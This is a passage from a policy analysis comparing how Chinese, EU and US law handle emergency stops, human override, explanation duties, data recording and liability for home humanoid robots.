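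Another Chinese ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, has come closer to a rule on override. Its ethical guidelines for robot research and development, issued on 30 November, call for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate what a robot is doing, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). But the guidelines are for developers, and it is unclear from Xinhua's account whether the owner, a visitor or only the manufacturer should be able to intervene.

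China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. Their recommended top speed near people is 0.5 metres a second, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). NEO can walk at 1.4 metres a second, and slowing to 0.5 would cut the energy of its forward motion to about an eighth. The limit wouldn't help if the robot toppled over. Under the standards, a robot should also succeed in at least 85% of its attempts to grasp fragile or easily deformed objects.

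Chinese officials appear to want robots to keep records that help explain accidents. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind the June standard, argued that without a trustworthy, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from misuse or a defect. The owner who finds a broken glass after a remote session has this problem. However, the ethics standard would require makers to delete data on time. If the limit is short, footage of an accident could disappear before the injured person finds a lawyer. The two standards need a common rule to preserve data after an accident and delete the rest.

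Stan reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. They know what their machines can do, which should keep the requirements practical, but they also have a reason to favour rules that their products already meet. For example, they may need little more than a software update to add a switch for emotions, but could have to redesign the legs to provide a reliable emergency stop.

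### The European Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It generally requires machines to have an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly, and that works in every operating mode. The stop must end the danger as fast as possible without creating new risks, and trigger protective movements where necessary. A humanoid that kneels before cutting its power could meet this requirement. The regulation exempts machines on which an emergency stop wouldn't reduce the risk. A maker might claim this exemption for a robot that falls over when stopped, but since the regulation allows protective movements, the maker would have to explain why the robot can't kneel first.

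The regulation adds requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- If software performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
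- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why".

The last of these comes closest in European law to a general duty on robots to explain themselves. The explanation must come before the action, while people can still object, but it doesn't have to be faithful. The duty applies only to explanations for operators, meaning people who run, clean or repair the machine, so it covers the owner but not a guest standing in the robot's path.

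The other requirements also give the owner less than they appear to. A maker could satisfy the rule on correction by retraining the network, without giving the owner any way to redirect the robot. The recorded decisions are only for national authorities checking whether the machine complies, so the owner of the broken glass can't demand them under this rule. A "defined task" is easy to specify for a welding arm but hard for a robot marketed as one that will try any chore.

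#### Whether the regulation covers a home robot

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Those rules set general safety requirements but have no comparable provisions on emergency stops or explaining planned actions. A Wi-Fi robot vacuum is plainly a household appliance. A humanoid that cooks and does the laundry arguably is too, since it does the work of several appliances and has a radio.

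There is also a good argument for counting these robots as machinery. The EU accepted ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, as a way to comply with the old machinery directive, and a robot that lifts people out of bed is far more dangerous than an ordinary household appliance. But until the European Commission or a court decides, a maker may be able to influence which law applies by how it describes the robot's purpose.

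The meaning of "self-evolving" is also uncertain, because the regulation doesn't define it. Makers could argue that a network that stops learning when it leaves the factory no longer evolves. The definition matters because an independent body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A robot that relies on a neural network to spot a child and stop would need that assessment, while one that used a simple laser scanner for the same job might not. This gives makers another reason to keep the safety function simple and separate from the network.

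### The AI Act: oversight and explanation

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes human override in more detail than the Machinery Regulation does. The people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to use a stop button or similar control to bring it to a halt in a safe state, which rules out simply cutting the power to a walking robot.

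However, Article 14 may not apply to a home robot's movements. The Act mainly treats a product as high-risk if other safety laws require an independent assessment of it. Amendments agreed in May 2026 removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and instead let the Commission add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of sensitive uses.

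That list includes recognising people's emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices. If UBTech sold a robot in Europe that read its owner's mood from such data, the software doing so would probably be high-risk and Article 14 would apply to it from December 2027. The software that moves a pan of hot oil could remain outside Article 14, although it is much more likely to seriously injure someone.

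Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation, but it applies to even fewer home robots. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that an organisation makes using a high-risk system from the list of sensitive uses. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of credit-scoring software, that person can ask the bank what part the software played. A guest scalded by a robot can't use Article 86 to ask why it kept walking. The robot's step isn't a decision of this kind, and the Act doesn't treat a person using AI privately at home as a "deployer", the party that must provide the explanation.

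Since August 2026, the European Union has required makers to design AI systems, including talking robots, so that people know they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. A humanoid with a plastic face may therefore not need to announce that it is AI, whereas China's plan would require it to remind people continually.

### The Product Liability Directive: evidence after an injury

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers home robots whether or not they count as machinery. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

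If a robot spills hot oil on a guest, the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, once the guest has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The court may protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the maker can try to prove otherwise. The court can also presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the guest shows that a defect is likely. Withholding evidence can therefore directly help the guest's case, whereas regulators took months to penalise Cruise for leaving the worst part of a crash out of its account.

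Under the directive, if the owner carelessly told a defective robot to carry on, the maker still owes the guest full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of it from the owner. If the careless owner is burned instead, the court can reduce the compensation. A mistake by a remote worker driving a robot that works properly is harder to classify, because the robot may not count as defective. In that case, the guest would probably have to sue the worker's employer for negligence under national law.

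This directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the Machinery Regulation requires records of the robot's safety decisions to remain available for only one year. A guest who waits eighteen months may win a disclosure order for data that no longer exists. Owners can protect themselves by asking for a copy early. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has entitled users of connected products to much of the data those products generate, though not to conclusions the maker has drawn from it.

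### One robot under both systems

This comparison uses a hypothetical humanoid robot that cooks dinner, chats with the family and reads their moods from their faces. A Chinese company makes it and sells it in China and the European Union. The European column is based on the assumption that the robot counts as self-evolving machinery.

| Question | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be able to stop it? | The user can turn off its emotional mode. MIIT has not yet put forward rules for stopping its body. | Anyone who can reach the emergency stop |
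| What must it reveal beforehand? | To everyone, that it is a robot. It must also ask the user before intimate contact. | To its operator, what it will do and why, where relevant. To everyone, that it is AI, unless obvious. |
| What must it reveal after an accident? | Its identifier, so that officials can trace those responsible. A standard on data recording is planned. | Its recorded safety decisions, to authorities. Relevant evidence, to an injured person with a court order. |
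| Who is liable for a defect? | The maker or seller, under general product liability law | The maker and the importer |
| When do the rules apply? | Perhaps from mid-2028, though general liability law already applies | Liability from 9 December 2026, machinery rules from 20 January 2027, oversight of mood reading from 2 December 2027 |

European law is more useful when a home robot is cooking, while China's planned rules are more useful when it is talking. Neither clearly gives visitors the right to know why the robot is coming towards them.

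### Objections from makers and critics

Makers can reasonably object to the cost of an independent assessment. If it were €200,000, it would add €20 to the price of each robot for a company selling 10,000, but €2,000 for a start-up selling 100. The German engineering association VDMA and other industry groups campaigned to take machinery out of the AI Act because they did not want to satisfy two overlapping laws. Repeated assessments could also delay software updates, including ones that fix dangerous faults.

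A stronger objection is that the rules use vague terms. A maker can measure whether a robot stops within two seconds, but not whether its companionship is "excessive". The maker might make the robot cold to everyone, or change nothing and hope that inspectors agree. The term "self-evolving" causes a similar problem in Europe, where a company may not know whether it needs an assessor until it has finished the design. Definitions and worked examples would remove much of this uncertainty without weakening the rules.

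Slower release hurts people who need help at home, but it matters less while home robots still fail at many household tasks. A few months' delay also gives engineers time to find faults before the robots reach thousands of families.

Critics have the better case on the gaps in the rules for homes. The European rules with the most detail on override may not apply to a cooking humanoid, and no current standard includes a test of whether a walking home robot gets down safely. Enforcement may also be weak. Makers of most machinery in Europe declare their own products compliant, and national authorities check only some of the products on sale. In China, companies may not sell products that fail a mandatory standard. That is a powerful sanction, but inspectors will need tests precise enough to show that a robot fails. Modern Robotics reports a provision that basic safety and care functions should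 not be behind a paywall. This would help poorer households, because a maker couldn't charge a subscription for a working stop control.

### The United States

No federal law in the United States appears to set specific requirements for explanation or override in home humanoids, but general consumer law applies. A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must promptly report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which can seek a recall. UL 3300, a safety standard that covers consumer robots, is voluntary. People who sue over an injury can demand the maker's internal records before trial, and can often get more of them than they could in Europe.

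US states have begun to regulate how AI talks to people. A California law in force since January 2026 requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person could mistake them for human. The law may cover a robot that builds a relationship with its owner, but it does not regulate the robot's physical actions, such as putting down a hot pan.
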